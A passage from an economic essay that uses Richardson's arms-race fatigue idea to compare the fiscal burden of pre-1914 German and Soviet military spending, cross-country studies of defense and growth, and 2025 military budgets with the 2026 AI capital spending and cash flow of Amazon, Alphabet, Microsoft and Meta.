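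How much cost restrained arming depended partly on which party was in office. Narizny (2003), in *Both Guns and Butter, or Neither*, argues that a big rearmament program usually needs progressive taxes and more government interference in the economy, both of which hurt the upper classes most. He therefore expects conservative governments facing a threat to prefer alliances and appeasement to arms. He compared governments in Britain, France and the United States over eight periods between 1895 and 1986, including Britain in 1907–14, and found that the left did more to strengthen the military in all but one case. If he is right, a country's fatigue coefficient can change at an election even if its arsenal and income stay the same.

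Germany had no equivalent of the People's Budget, partly for constitutional reasons. The central government, known as the Reich, had to pay for the army and the navy, but the 25 states kept the direct taxes, including the income tax. The Reich lived mainly on tariffs and on taxes on goods such as beer, sugar, salt and tobacco. Hefeker (2001), in *The agony of central power*, describes how the states, which feared a strong center and could veto fiscal laws in the federal council, worked to preserve this arrangement. From 1879 a rule called the Franckenstein clause obliged the Reich to hand over to the states any tariff and tobacco tax revenue above a set amount, at first 130 million marks. The states in turn owed contributions when the Reich ran short, but their net payments fell from 22.7 percent of its regular revenue in 1872–74 to 2.5 percent in 1910–13.

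Class interests made it hard for Germany to raise taxes. Consumption taxes fell heavily on workers, and the governing parties feared that raising them would drive voters to the left. Landowners opposed taxes on wealth. In 1909, the year of Britain's People's Budget, the Reichstag (parliament) refused to extend the inheritance tax, and Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow resigned.

So the Reich borrowed. Its constitution allowed this for "extraordinary" expenses without defining them, and the Reichstag often found it easier to call an expense extraordinary than to pass a tax. The states were borrowing too, so the Reich had to compete with them for lenders. German bonds paid higher interest than British and French ones, and after 1900 German rates rose above even Italy's. Hefeker thinks lenders were charging for risk, although he notes that not every historian agrees.

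This debt was a modest burden on the Reich. Payments on it took 6.0 percent of the Reich's spending in 1911–13, hardly more than the 5.7 percent of 1891–95, and in 1913 the Reich owed only 16 percent of Germany's public debt. Hefeker's figures also imply a light defense burden. The Reich spent 6.2 percent of national income in 1913, and about 53 percent of its budget went to defense, so defense took roughly 3.3 percent of national income. Germany therefore had the wealth to spend more, but the Reich lacked the votes to raise taxes.

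The historian Niall Ferguson drew much the same conclusion long before he wrote about AI. In a 1994 article, excerpted in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, he argues that Germany "could and should have spent more on defence before 1914" and that its fiscal structure prevented it. He calls this a root cause of the war. On that view, financial restraint was dangerous because a country that could not keep up had a reason to fight before it fell further behind. Piaggio's question about bankruptcy or war then has a different answer, since difficulty paying for arms could itself make war more attractive.

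### Did money or strategy end the naval race?

By 1912 Germany was turning back to its army. Army bills in 1912 and 1913 enlarged the force, the second by more than 100,000 men in peacetime. To pay for this expansion, the Reichstag voted a one-time levy of about a billion marks on wealth and high incomes. That was about £50 million, or about half of Germany's defense budget for 1913. The Social Democrats opposed the army bill but voted for the levy because the rich would pay it.

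The argument that money ended the naval race starts from Britain's response, which Germany could not match. Each German attempt to raise revenue for more ships met the same domestic obstacles. Bönker describes a growing number of critics, inside and outside the government, who pointed to Britain's superior finances. When war came, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58 percent of the British number, well short of the two-thirds that Tirpitz had planned.

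The strategic case is that Germany needed soldiers more than ships. The same critics had good reason to want land power put first again, because France and Russia were spending more every year. The levy is the best evidence for this case. In 1913 the government found £50 million for the army, which shows that taxpayers could still pay more and that enough deputies would tax property for this purpose.

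The slower pace of German shipbuilding is also weaker evidence of strain than it looks. The 1908 law scheduled four ships a year for four years and two a year after that, so the drop in 1912 was planned from the start. That year's navy bill also added three ships to the schedule. This fits Smith's reading of the fatigue coefficient as movement toward a target better than it fits exhaustion.

Germany's fiscal system forced it to choose between its army and its navy, and strategy probably determined the choice. With Britain's power to tax, Germany might have paid for both. Instead, spending more on ships left less for soldiers, and the army eventually took priority. Cost therefore restrained Germany's naval spending without restraining the wider arms race. In 1913, Germany's defence budget rose by 40 percent, France added £11.5 million to its own and Russia added £10.2 million, and the total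 grew faster than in any earlier year of Richardson's table.

Britain also felt the expense, so its leaders wanted an agreement that would fix naval competition at a cheaper level while keeping Britain clearly ahead. The War Secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912 to explore one. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, since neither side would accept a disadvantage and Tirpitz could block any compromise. Cutting shipbuilding would also have hurt particular firms and regions, and their allies in politics and the press resisted. The state still paid every bill, but some of the money went to people who then lobbied for more ships. This effect works against fatigue, and Richardson's equations have no separate term for it.

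### How heavy was the Soviet burden?

Germany and the Soviet Union both published budgets, but the Soviet defense figure was false. It put defense spending at 17 to 18 billion rubles every year in the 1970s and early 1980s, or 2.8 percent of national income in 1980. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence*, calls this "a transparent lie". Two former Soviet officials later explained that the government booked weapons purchases and military research under spending on the national economy, which left little in the defense budget except the running costs of the armed forces.

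Western analysts therefore had to build their own estimates. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used satellite photographs and other intelligence to estimate how many missiles, ships, aircraft and soldiers the Soviet Union had or was adding each year, and what each would have cost in dollars. It then converted the total into rubles, using Soviet prices where it knew them and estimated conversion rates where it did not. Others worked from Soviet statistics. William Lee, a former CIA employee who became one of the agency's fiercest critics, started with the output of the machinery industry, subtracted everything that civilians and other industries appeared to receive, and treated the remainder as weapons. This method is fragile because small errors in two large numbers produce a big error in the difference between them. However, a 1937 document in the Soviet archives shows that officials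 worried about exactly this calculation.

Harrison collected the results for 1980:

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of national income | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget, as published | 17.1 | 2.8% | official figure |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 48.7 | 7.9% | official budget plus parts of other items |
| Soviet budget, on the 1989 basis | 48.9 | 7.9% | official figure, restated |
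| Dmitri Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% | reconstruction of hidden flows in the national accounts |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% | counted forces multiplied by prices |
| William Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% | remainder of machinery output |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% | official budget plus larger parts of other items |

The CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending had been much lower a few years earlier. In May 1976 the agency raised its estimate for 1970 from 29 billion rubles to between 40 and 50 billion, and its estimate for 1975 from 34 billion to between 55 and 60 billion. The estimated share of national income rose from less than 8 percent to between 11 and 13 percent. According to James Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, about 90 percent of the increase came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs, not from the discovery of more weapons. The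 Soviet economy used far more resources to make those weapons than the agency had thought.

This result complicates any attempt to measure fatigue. Soviet forces looked no stronger after the revision, so an American planner had no new reason to react, but the estimated strain on the Soviet economy had risen by half or more. The revision also changed the estimated trend in the burden. Earlier CIA figures had shown a marked decline in the military share since the 1950s, as *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* complained at the time, while the new ones showed hardly any.

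Lee said that the CIA revised its estimate only because intelligence had obtained a Soviet figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970, far above the agency's own. The CIA replied that the new prices would have led to the revision anyway. The quarrel was bitter, although Lee's numbers and the CIA's ended up close together. Their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because each camp adjusted its figures under criticism from the others.

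Estimates of the Soviet defense burden vary with the prices used, even when everyone agrees on the quantities. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense*, which uses figures from before the revision, gives the burden as about 8 percent of national income in rubles and 11 percent in dollars. A photocopied Soviet report dated January 1981 puts military spending well above every other estimate. Harrison thinks it may be authentic but can't confirm where it came from.

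The true share for 1980 was probably between 8 and 17 percent, with more methods producing estimates in the upper half of that range. For comparison, the Pentagon's budget in 1986 was 6.7 percent of American national income, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

### What the burden did to Soviet growth

In theory, even a defense burden as heavy as 15 percent has no simple link to slow growth. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to consumption, 30 to investment and 10 to defense. If the government raises defense to 15 by cutting consumption, households are about 8 percent poorer, but the economy keeps growing at the old rate. If it cuts investment instead, growth slows for some years. In the standard model, the economy then settles with less capital and growth returns to the old rate. Harrison uses these two cases to show why a high but steady military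 share need not slow an economy permanently.

He also gives a reason the Soviet case might be different. If machines can't easily replace workers, growth requires investment to take an ever larger share of output, and a fixed military share hinders growth a little more each year.

The best-known statistical study, Easterly and Fischer's *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education, and that defense spending had "modestly contributed" to the decline. The working paper version calls the evidence on defense tentative. Easterly and Fischer's main explanation is that capital substituted poorly for labor, so each additional machine added less and less to output. Japan and South Korea also grew by accumulating capital but did not suffer in the same way. Beare's *The Soviet Economic Decline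 Revisited* later identified a simple error in the econometric work on the slowdown and found that correcting it changed the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer published a reply in 2008. The evidence probably supports no more than a modest role for defense spending in the decline.

The timing doesn't suggest a large effect either. On the CIA's later figures, which Noren gives in constant 1982 prices, the military share fell from 24 percent in 1951 to 14 percent in 1959, then stayed between 14 and 16 percent until 1990. The burden was heaviest at the start of a period of fast growth. The economic historian Robert Allen ranks the Soviet economy of 1928 to 1970 as arguably the second most successful in the world, after Japan's. Growth slowed later, while the military share hardly changed. *Gorbachev's Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts average growth at 4 percent a year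 between 1969 and 1975 and 2 percent between 1975 and 1985.

The share may understate the damage, though, because the military had first claim on scientists, engineers and the better materials, and spending in rubles is a poor measure of that. A 1964 CIA paper listed the military's demand for scarce scientists and engineers among the possible causes of slowing industrial productivity, and a 1983 CIA paper included the military's priority among the reasons for the industrial slump. Nobody seems to have estimated this effect convincingly.

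### Did American rearmament force a Soviet retreat?

Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of defense spending well before Ronald Reagan took office, but the CIA kept reporting growth of 4 to 5 percent a year until 1982. It then reexamined its estimates and found that weapons purchases had been flat since about 1975, while spending on operations, maintenance and research had still grown slowly. Noren recalls strong resistance to the new estimates among CIA leaders and in the Defense Department, where Reagan's build-up was accelerating.

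The dispute over why Soviet purchases leveled off resembles the one about Germany on a smaller scale. CIA analysts blamed the economic slowdown, with its bottlenecks in transport, energy and raw materials. According to the Los Angeles Times, Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director, suggested instead that Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s may have regarded the threat as manageable and "the existing high level of procurement as enough". An unpublished CIA draft concluded that the slower growth was most likely part of the five-year plan from the beginning. That conclusion is compatible with both the analysts' view that costs restrained purchases and Gates's suggestion that Soviet leaders had reached the level they wanted.

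In *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) asked why the military budget had risen without a break for two decades while the economy slowed. He doubted that foreign threats explained much of the rise and pointed to the leadership's priorities and to a decision-making apparatus that preserved them. He wrote before the CIA discovered that growth in military spending had slowed, so some of the growth he set out to explain had not happened. But total spending did keep rising, and inertia describes that well.

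American military spending, meanwhile, accelerated. A CIA comparison in dollars puts the cost of Soviet forces 50 percent above American spending in 1976 but only about 15 percent above it in 1983, at $235 billion against $204 billion. The Soviet Union did not respond by buying more weapons during those years. If it did so at all, it was between 1985 and 1987, when its purchases of aircraft and missiles jumped. Purchases then fell sharply, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a 14.2 percent cut in military spending, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reported.

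Harrison sets out the mechanism that people who credit American pressure have in mind, using a model based on the work of Murray Wolfson. The Soviet state needs a minimum of investment to replace worn-out capital, of consumption to keep its people loyal, and of arms to deter the United States. If American arms spending grows faster than the Soviet economy, the three minimums eventually add up to more than the country can produce, and at least one cannot be met. Lee held a similar view at the time. He believed that the Soviet economy could not support a larger military effort, so arms control would merely spare it a contest in which only the United States could still expand.

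Harrison finds the model less convincing on closer inspection. States under strain rarely meet a sharp limit. Germany tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 under heavy bombing while continuing to invest. The order of events also doesn't fit the model well. Gorbachev relaxed the military minimum in the late 1980s to leave more for consumption and investment, and the economy began to collapse in 1990, after the pressure had eased.

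That objection counts against the claim that the arms race caused the collapse. It counts much less against the claim that cost caused the retreat, since a leader who cuts his forces to make room for civilian needs is doing what the fatigue term describes, and Gorbachev knew how heavy the burden was. It is harder to say whether Reagan made the difference. Noren puts most weight on the long decline in growth, which was under way by the 1960s, and leaves open how far the American build-up explains the jump of 1985–87. If the build-up does explain the jump, it led first to more Soviet weapons and only later to fewer. The record supports, at most, the claim that the build-up made an old problem more urgent.

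The Soviet collapse had many other causes. World energy prices fell after 1985, and the country suffered the Chernobyl accident, an earthquake in Armenia and several bad harvests. Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol cost the state much of its tax revenue, his reforms broke up central planning before markets could replace it, and in 1991 the republics refused to fund the union budget. Even disarmament did some harm, because arms factories that suddenly had orders for consumer goods could not switch quickly, and production dropped.

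### How soon the cost told, and on whom

Germany showed financial strain within about ten years of the first Navy Bill and turned to the army after about fifteen. The Soviet Union kept its military share near 15 percent from 1960, stopped increasing its weapons purchases around 1975 and made deep cuts only at the end of the 1980s. Such delays matter a good deal in Richardson's model. By Faria and Martynyuk's formula for two identical sides, a ten-year delay is safe only if the sum of a and k is less than about 0.16 a year.

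Defense took about 3 percent of German national income and perhaps five times that share of the Soviet Union's, yet military spending met resistance sooner in Germany. Money for German ships depended on the states, the Reichstag and the bond market, and each could refuse or demand better terms. Soviet planners fixed the military and investment budgets, and Harrison shows that households then received whatever was left. Conscripts served for very low pay. In 1962, with military spending rising and harvests poor, the government raised meat prices by 30 percent, put off tax cuts and built less housing. Soviet citizens bore the expense but had few ways to get the military budget cut.

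The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* treats the cost to the economy and the leaders' perception of that cost as separate questions. Soviet leaders could overlook the cost for a long time. In 1971 the CIA's director told Congress that the Soviet economy was so large that even slow growth would add a great deal of output. The leaders could also let defense's share of the economy rise gradually. If that share starts at 15 percent and defense spending grows by 4.5 percent a year while the economy grows by 2 percent, the share is still only about 19 percent ten years later.

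In both races, the side with less money to draw on felt the strain first. Germany could not yet tax its rich in 1909, whereas Britain could. The Soviet Union was trying to match a country with about twice its national income, and by 1963 the CIA believed Soviet leaders could see that the arms and space races were hurting Soviet growth much more than American growth. The Soviet Union's one source of income from weapons, selling them abroad, was small, though in 1984 the CIA expected Moscow to sell more to earn foreign currency. The Soviet population paid for the rest of the military spending.

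## What military spending costs an economy: the cross-country studies

Germany before 1914 and the Soviet Union both had obvious trouble paying for their arms, so their cases may overstate what arming usually costs. Economists have tried to estimate the usual cost by comparing military spending and growth across dozens of countries. After fifty years and several hundred estimates, they still disagree about whether the effect on growth is positive or negative, though the averages on both sides are small.

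### How arming could slow growth or speed it up

A government that wants more weapons has to raise taxes, borrow or cut something else. Taxes leave households and companies with less to spend, and borrowing can raise interest rates and discourage private investment. Arms factories also hire engineers and skilled workers who would otherwise have worked for civilian companies, and moving people and machinery between industries takes time and money. *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth* (Simpartl, 2024) lists several studies from the 1980s and 1990s that link a heavier defense burden to lower investment or saving.

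Arming can also help an economy. Military orders put idle factories and unemployed people to work. Large orders let manufacturers produce on a bigger scale and learn cheaper methods. Military research sometimes leads to civilian products, and people are more willing to invest in a country that is safe from invasion.

The balance depends on circumstances. A poor country that imports its tanks pays for them but gets hardly any of the factory jobs, while a rich country that builds its own during a recession may lose very little. A single estimate is unlikely to fit both.

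### From Benoit to the meta-analyses

The debate began with the economist Emile Benoit, who compared 44 developing countries from 1950 to 1965. In 1973 he reported that those with the heaviest defense burdens generally grew fastest. This was only a correlation, and other factors could explain it. For example, many of the heavily armed countries received a lot of foreign aid, which could have paid for both arms and growth.

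In 1983, Saadet Deger and Ron Smith tried to separate the ways military spending affects growth, using data on 50 developing countries and separate equations for growth and saving. They found that military spending directly raised growth by a small amount but also reduced saving, which more than canceled the gain. In *Guns and Growth*, a report for the Kiel Institute, a German economic research institute, Ilzetzki (2025) describes how the debate then stalled. In a 1995 review, Rati Ram called Benoit's result "fragile" but also found little support for the view that defense spending harms growth overall.

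Later researchers pooled the estimates in meta-analyses. The original studies use different units, so a meta-analysis can convert each result into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the defense burden and growth move together after controlling for the study's other variables.

Alptekin and Levine (2012), in *Military expenditure and economic growth*, pooled 169 estimates from 32 studies and found a very small positive average effect, a partial correlation of about 0.06. Churchill and Yew, in *The Effect of Military Expenditure on Growth*, found that positive effects were stronger in developed countries than in poorer ones. Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt, in *Meta-analysis, military expenditures and growth*, extended Alptekin and Levine's work to a much larger sample of studies and no longer found a positive average effect. Simpartl then pooled 405 estimates from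 67 studies and found an average of about −0.07. After he corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results, the average was between −0.05 and −0.11.

These results have opposite signs, but both are small. The square of a partial correlation gives the share of the remaining variation in growth that the defense burden accounts for, which is about 0.3 percent for Alptekin and Levine's average and about 0.5 percent for Simpartl's. A partial correlation doesn't measure how much growth a country loses for each dollar it spends on defense, so military spending could still have a sizable effect in some countries despite the weak average.

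Simpartl's suggestion that countries would gain economically from cutting their military burdens is stronger than his estimates support, since most of them fall short of the threshold he uses for an economically significant effect. He also left out 143 papers that used methods such as Granger causality tests, which are used to check whether past military spending helps to predict growth or past growth helps to predict military spending. He excluded them because such tests reveal little about the size of an effect, but they are among the few that can help show whether changes in spending or growth came first.

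Results also vary with the period studied. Among studies that rely mainly on post-Cold War data, 53 percent report that military spending harms growth, compared with 38 percent of those that use earlier data. Simpartl also finds more negative results in studies that cover the 1990s, when many countries disarmed. That might be a peace dividend, meaning the growth a country gains by moving resources out of the military. But Ilzetzki points out that defense spending fell from about 8 percent of GDP in the 1960s to less than 4 percent in the United States, and from 5 percent to below 1.5 percent in the European Union. Growth slowed in both over the same period, so disarmament can't have been the main influence on growth in either place.

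### Growth also pays for arms

Reverse causation is the most serious weakness of these studies. A growing economy brings in more tax revenue, and the government can spend some of it on weapons, so military spending appears to cause growth that came first. War creates the opposite error, because it raises military spending and destroys output at the same time, so the spending appears to cause damage done by the fighting.

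The defense burden also creates an arithmetical problem because GDP is its denominator. If a country spends 3 on defense out of an income of 100, and its income grows to 110 while the defense budget stays the same, its burden falls from 3 percent to 2.7 percent. Fast growth is then correlated with a lower burden in the data, even if military spending had no effect on growth.

Military spending would still have a cost even if studies reliably found that it had no effect on growth. A country that spends 3 percent of its income on defense every year could grow as fast as one that spends nothing and still have 3 percent less for everything else. Coe and Dalton's *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* measures this cost as the market value of the labor and goods that militaries use up. It estimates that arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war between 1960 and 2008. The method assumes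 that the economy would otherwise have put all those resources to good use, which is too strong an assumption for a recession, but it measures a cost that growth studies miss.

### What happens after a build-up begins

Newer work follows individual build-ups instead of comparing averages. *Defense Spending* (Balima, Bebee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), identifies 215 spending booms in 164 economies since 1946. A boom starts when the two-year average of a country's defense spending rises by at least 1 percent of GDP, and ends when defense spending falls as a share of GDP. On average, booms lasted 2.7 years and raised that share by 2.7 percentage points.

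About two years after a peacetime boom in military spending began, GDP was more than 3 percent higher than in periods without one. Prices rose by almost 3.6 percent, but that effect faded. Some of the extra GDP probably reflects reverse causation, so Balima and colleagues looked for booms that began for reasons unrelated to the country's own economy. They asked the language model GPT-5 to classify the causes of all 116 peacetime booms, checked its answers by hand, and kept the 59 that they attributed to foreign threats or alliance commitments. They excluded Libya's 1969 build-up, for example, because oil revenue helped to pay for it.

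The IMF estimate based on those 59 booms is a multiplier of about 1, meaning that GDP rises by about a dollar for each extra dollar of military spending. At a multiplier of 1, the economy produces the additional weapons without reducing total civilian output. At 0.6, each extra dollar of military spending reduces civilian output by 40 cents, and at 1.5 it raises civilian output by 50 cents. The estimate's uncertainty range includes all three values.

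Ilzetzki's survey gives a similar range of multipliers. The lowest he reports is 0.6, and comparisons between American states that received more or fewer military contracts give about 1.5. The state comparisons are stronger evidence of causation, but they miss how interest rates and federal taxes hold back the national economy, because every state faces the same ones. He expects that raising defense spending in Europe from 2 to 3.5 percent of GDP would add 0.9 to 1.5 percent to GDP, which implies a multiplier between 0.6 and 1. Economists still dispute whether the effect is larger when there is idle capacity, as the theory predicts.

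With a multiplier of 1, an extra dollar of military spending raises GDP by a dollar, but the government recovers only part of what it spent. If taxes take 35 percent of GDP, it gets back 35 cents. The multiplier would have to be about 2.9 for the spending to pay for itself, and Ilzetzki notes that few estimates are that large.

Countries that import their weapons recover less of their military spending as domestic output, because the orders employ people abroad. SUERF's *Macroeconomic impacts of EU defense spending* estimates that the multiplier after one year is about three times as large in a country that imports little of its equipment as in one that imports a lot. Nearly 80 percent of European defense procurement comes from suppliers outside the European Union, according to Ilzetzki.

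### Guns, butter and debt

The guns-versus-butter argument predicts that governments cut civilian spending when they arm. Marzian and Trebesch, in *Guns and Butter*, tested this on 114 military booms in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022 and found little evidence of cuts to social spending. Governments paid for wartime booms mainly with debt and for peacetime booms with a mix of debt and taxes. *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup* (2025), by the same economists, reports that governments relied more on debt for larger build-ups.

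The IMF study finds the same pattern on average, but with a large minority of exceptions. About two-thirds of the money for a typical boom in military spending comes from larger deficits. Three years after the boom starts, public debt is higher by about 7 percent of GDP, or 14 percent in wartime. But in 26 percent of the booms, the money came mainly from cuts elsewhere in the budget. In those cases, civilian spending other than interest fell by more than 20 percent after inflation within three years. Social spending fell by about 1 percent of GDP, with cuts to health, education and social protection.

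Recessions may also make it easier for a government to postpone choosing between military and social spending. Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2025), in *The Fiscal Legacy of War*, found that in US downturns since the Second World War, military spending and payments to households rose together, usually financed by borrowing.

Someone still has to repay the debt or pay interest on it. In the Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025), Trebesch ranks NATO's current rearmament among the largest in Western industrialized countries in 150 years and expects it to burden taxpayers for a long time. Private companies may be affected sooner. Balima and colleagues examined 4.6 million firms in 41 countries and found that when a military spending boom came with rising public debt, firms' investment depended more on their own cash, a sign that outside funding had become harder to get.

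Borrowing therefore delays both the cost and the restraint that the cost imposes. On average, cuts to other spending become important only in the later years of a boom, after most of the additional military spending has taken place. Faria and Martynyuk found this kind of delay destabilizing.

### What weapons give back

Military research is the part of defense spending most likely to pay for itself. In theory, a government that funds research on jet engines might only pay for work that manufacturers would have done anyway, or it might make their own research more productive.

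Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, compared industries across wealthy countries and companies within France. To separate the effect of public research funding from an industry's own prospects, they used changes in defense research funding, which mostly follow military and political events. When government funding rose by 10 percent, privately funded research in the same industry or company rose by roughly 5 percent, and productivity rose as well. This is good evidence about research, but research is a small part of most military budgets. Ilzetzki puts it at 16 percent of military spending in the United States and 4.5 percent in the European Union.

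Manufacturers can also learn to produce more efficiently by filling military orders. Ilzetzki studied American aircraft plants in the Second World War and found that a 1 percent increase in demand raised productivity by 0.4 percent within a year, with larger gains on production lines that were already near capacity. The aircraft makers learned mainly by copying methods that car makers already used. An industry can gain from adopting such methods only once, so the wartime figure is probably a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary arms order today.

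Ilzetzki suggests that a temporary increase in military spending of 1 percent of GDP could raise long-run productivity by a quarter of a percent through research and learning combined. That seems too optimistic as a general rule. If every year's spending had this effect, a country that kept military spending higher by 3 percent of GDP would grow about 0.75 percentage points a year faster. A difference that large should be easy to see in the cross-country studies, but they don't show it. Some researchers also doubt that technology still flows mainly from the military to civilian industry. Simpartl cites work by Dunne and Watson suggesting that militaries now benefit more from civilian inventions than civilian industry does from military ones.

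Exports recover some costs more directly. If a fighter costs $10 billion to develop and its manufacturer sells 100 of them abroad for $30 million more than each costs to build, the exports contribute $3 billion, or 30 percent of the development cost. The government gets a share of that money only if its contract provides for one. Otherwise it gets only taxes on the manufacturer's profits and perhaps a lower price for its own aircraft, because a longer production run makes each one cheaper to build.

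No country could pay for its whole military through arms exports. In the NATO and EU countries with detailed figures, about 80 percent of defense spending goes to personnel, supplies and running costs. Even if exports covered the full price of every weapon these governments bought, they would still have to fund the other 80 percent. The IMF study finds larger multipliers in countries where exports make up an above-median share of the arms trade, but probably because less of their military spending goes to foreign suppliers.

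Weapons spending was thus never a pure loss to the economy. The important difference from a data center is who collects the return. A cloud company keeps the revenue from its customers, whereas the benefits of military research are spread across the economy, and the government that paid for it gets back only what it collects in taxes on them.

### Military budgets in 2025

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, the highest it has recorded. After inflation, that was 2.9 percent more than in 2024.

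| | Spending in 2025, $ billion | Real change since 2016 | Share of GDP in 2016 | Share of GDP in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,887 | +41% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| United States | 954 | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China (estimate) | 336 | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Russia (estimate) | 190 | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Germany | 114 | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | +32% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Ukraine (estimate) | 84 | +1,501% | 3.7% | 40% |

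China's figures show why Richardson's equations need to include national income. Its military spending rose by 62 percent in nine years, but the share of national income spent on the military did not change, because the economy grew just as fast. Without national income, the equations would predict that fatigue, the restraint from the cost of arms, slowed China more each year as its arsenal grew.

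The other rows show that the cost of military spending to an economy is only loosely tied to how much it restrains the government. Ukraine carries by far the heaviest military burden in the world, yet its spending still rose by 20 percent in 2025. It is fighting for survival, and its partners gave or lent its government $52 billion that year. The largest part was a loan that Ukraine will not have to service, because interest on frozen Russian assets should repay it. Russia also kept increasing its spending, although the military now takes 20 percent of its government budget. Cost has affected Russia's choice of weapons more than its total spending, with a shift toward large numbers of cheap weapons such as drones.

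Britain's burden is much lighter, but its government feels more constrained. It has cut foreign aid to make room for defense, and SIPRI expects that reaching Britain's later target of 3 percent of GDP will probably require higher taxes or further cuts, since more borrowing does not look sustainable. Marzian and Trebesch see a precedent in the 1930s, when Britain put a balanced budget ahead of rearmament and was badly prepared for Nazi Germany's attack.

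Germany had a similar restraint and removed it. Its "debt brake" limits the federal deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP, but since 2025 military spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts toward the limit. German military spending rose by 24 percent that year. The government could now borrow to buy weapons, although they were no cheaper for the German economy. Before 1914, the Reich could not bypass the states and the Reichstag so easily.

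A fall in spending can mislead in the same way, because it can look like fatigue when it has another cause. American military spending dropped by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because Washington approved no new money for military aid to Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as American military spending.

### How large is fatigue, and what is its sign?

For weapons, the evidence favors a positive fatigue coefficient. Tax revenue, research and exports return part of what a government spends on arms, but usually much less than the full amount. A military's reinvestment rate is therefore slightly above the zero that a pure Richardson model would assume, but too low to make the fatigue coefficient negative.

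The size of the fatigue coefficient is harder to establish, because growth studies estimate how the defense burden affects the economy, whereas the coefficient describes how a country's existing arms affect its later arming. Lost growth could connect the two, since a poorer country can afford fewer weapons, but the connection is weak. Suppose, pessimistically, that raising the defense burden from 3 to 4 percent of GDP reduced growth by 0.2 percentage points a year. After five years the economy would be about 1 percent smaller than otherwise, and so would a military budget fixed at 4 percent of GDP. A fatigue coefficient of 0.2 a year, with no rival or grievance, would cut armaments by 63 percent over the same five years. If fatigue is anywhere near that strong, it must come from resistance to taxes, debt and budget cuts, which can stop a government's buildup long before the economy suffers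 much.

What happens after a boom is the best clue to that resistance. The defense burden returned to its original level within ten years in 103 of the 215 booms and stayed higher in the other 112. During the first three years, governments paid for the average temporary boom entirely through deficits, while higher revenue covered about half the cost of the average lasting one. Governments that failed to raise taxes may have had to give up their new forces, which would be much like the fatigue Richardson imagined. But a government that expects a threat to pass also has good reason to borrow and then disarm, so the temporary build-ups may instead have ended because the threat passed.

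## Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta: AI investment and the cash that pays for it

Governments meet resistance to arms spending because taxpayers bear the cost and get little of it back in cash. The biggest builders of AI data centers, by contrast, earn money from customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, rent out computing power through their cloud businesses. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses nearly all of its computing power itself. In 2024 all four could pay for their building with cash from their operations, but by the third quarter of 2026 only Microsoft could.

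### What the four companies spend

The four companies reported capex of roughly $150 billion in 2023 and about $250 billion in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, their capex passed $210 billion, 84 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their capex forecasts to investors for the whole of 2026 add up to $720–740 billion.

Amazon's accounts show the acceleration. In the twelve months to September 2023, the company spent about $50 billion on property and equipment, after subtracting incentives and proceeds from property and equipment sales. It spent $65 billion the next year, $116 billion the year after, and $211 billion in the year to September 2026.

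The four companies' spending guidance for 2026 equals about 2.4 percent of American GDP, which SIPRI's figures for 2025 imply was about $31 trillion. It is also roughly three quarters of what the United States spent on its military in 2025, and more than twice SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending.

The comparison is rough. The companies build in many countries and import much of their equipment, and Amazon's total includes robots and satellites. But military budgets also cover salaries, fuel and maintenance, whereas capital expenditure covers only long-lived assets, so the companies' spending would look even larger next to weapons purchases alone.

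### Fast-growing clouds, shrinking cash

Cloud revenue grew quickly at all three companies that sell computing power, yet free cash flow was negative at two of them, and at Meta. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, sets the results side by side. These are the figures for July to September 2026 only, in billions of dollars:

| | Cloud revenue | Growth in a year | Cash from operations | Capex paid in cash | Free cash flow |
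|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 46.0 (AWS) | 39% | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 30.7 (Google Cloud) | 103% | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 33.2 (Azure) | 48% | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 |
| Meta | none | n/a | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

The capex column adds up to about $202 billion. The $210 billion total is higher mainly because it includes equipment that Amazon and Microsoft acquired through leases.

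Google Cloud's growth rate isn't quite comparable with those of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, because Google has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs. Customers pay for a system once, rather than continuing to pay as they do when they rent computing power.

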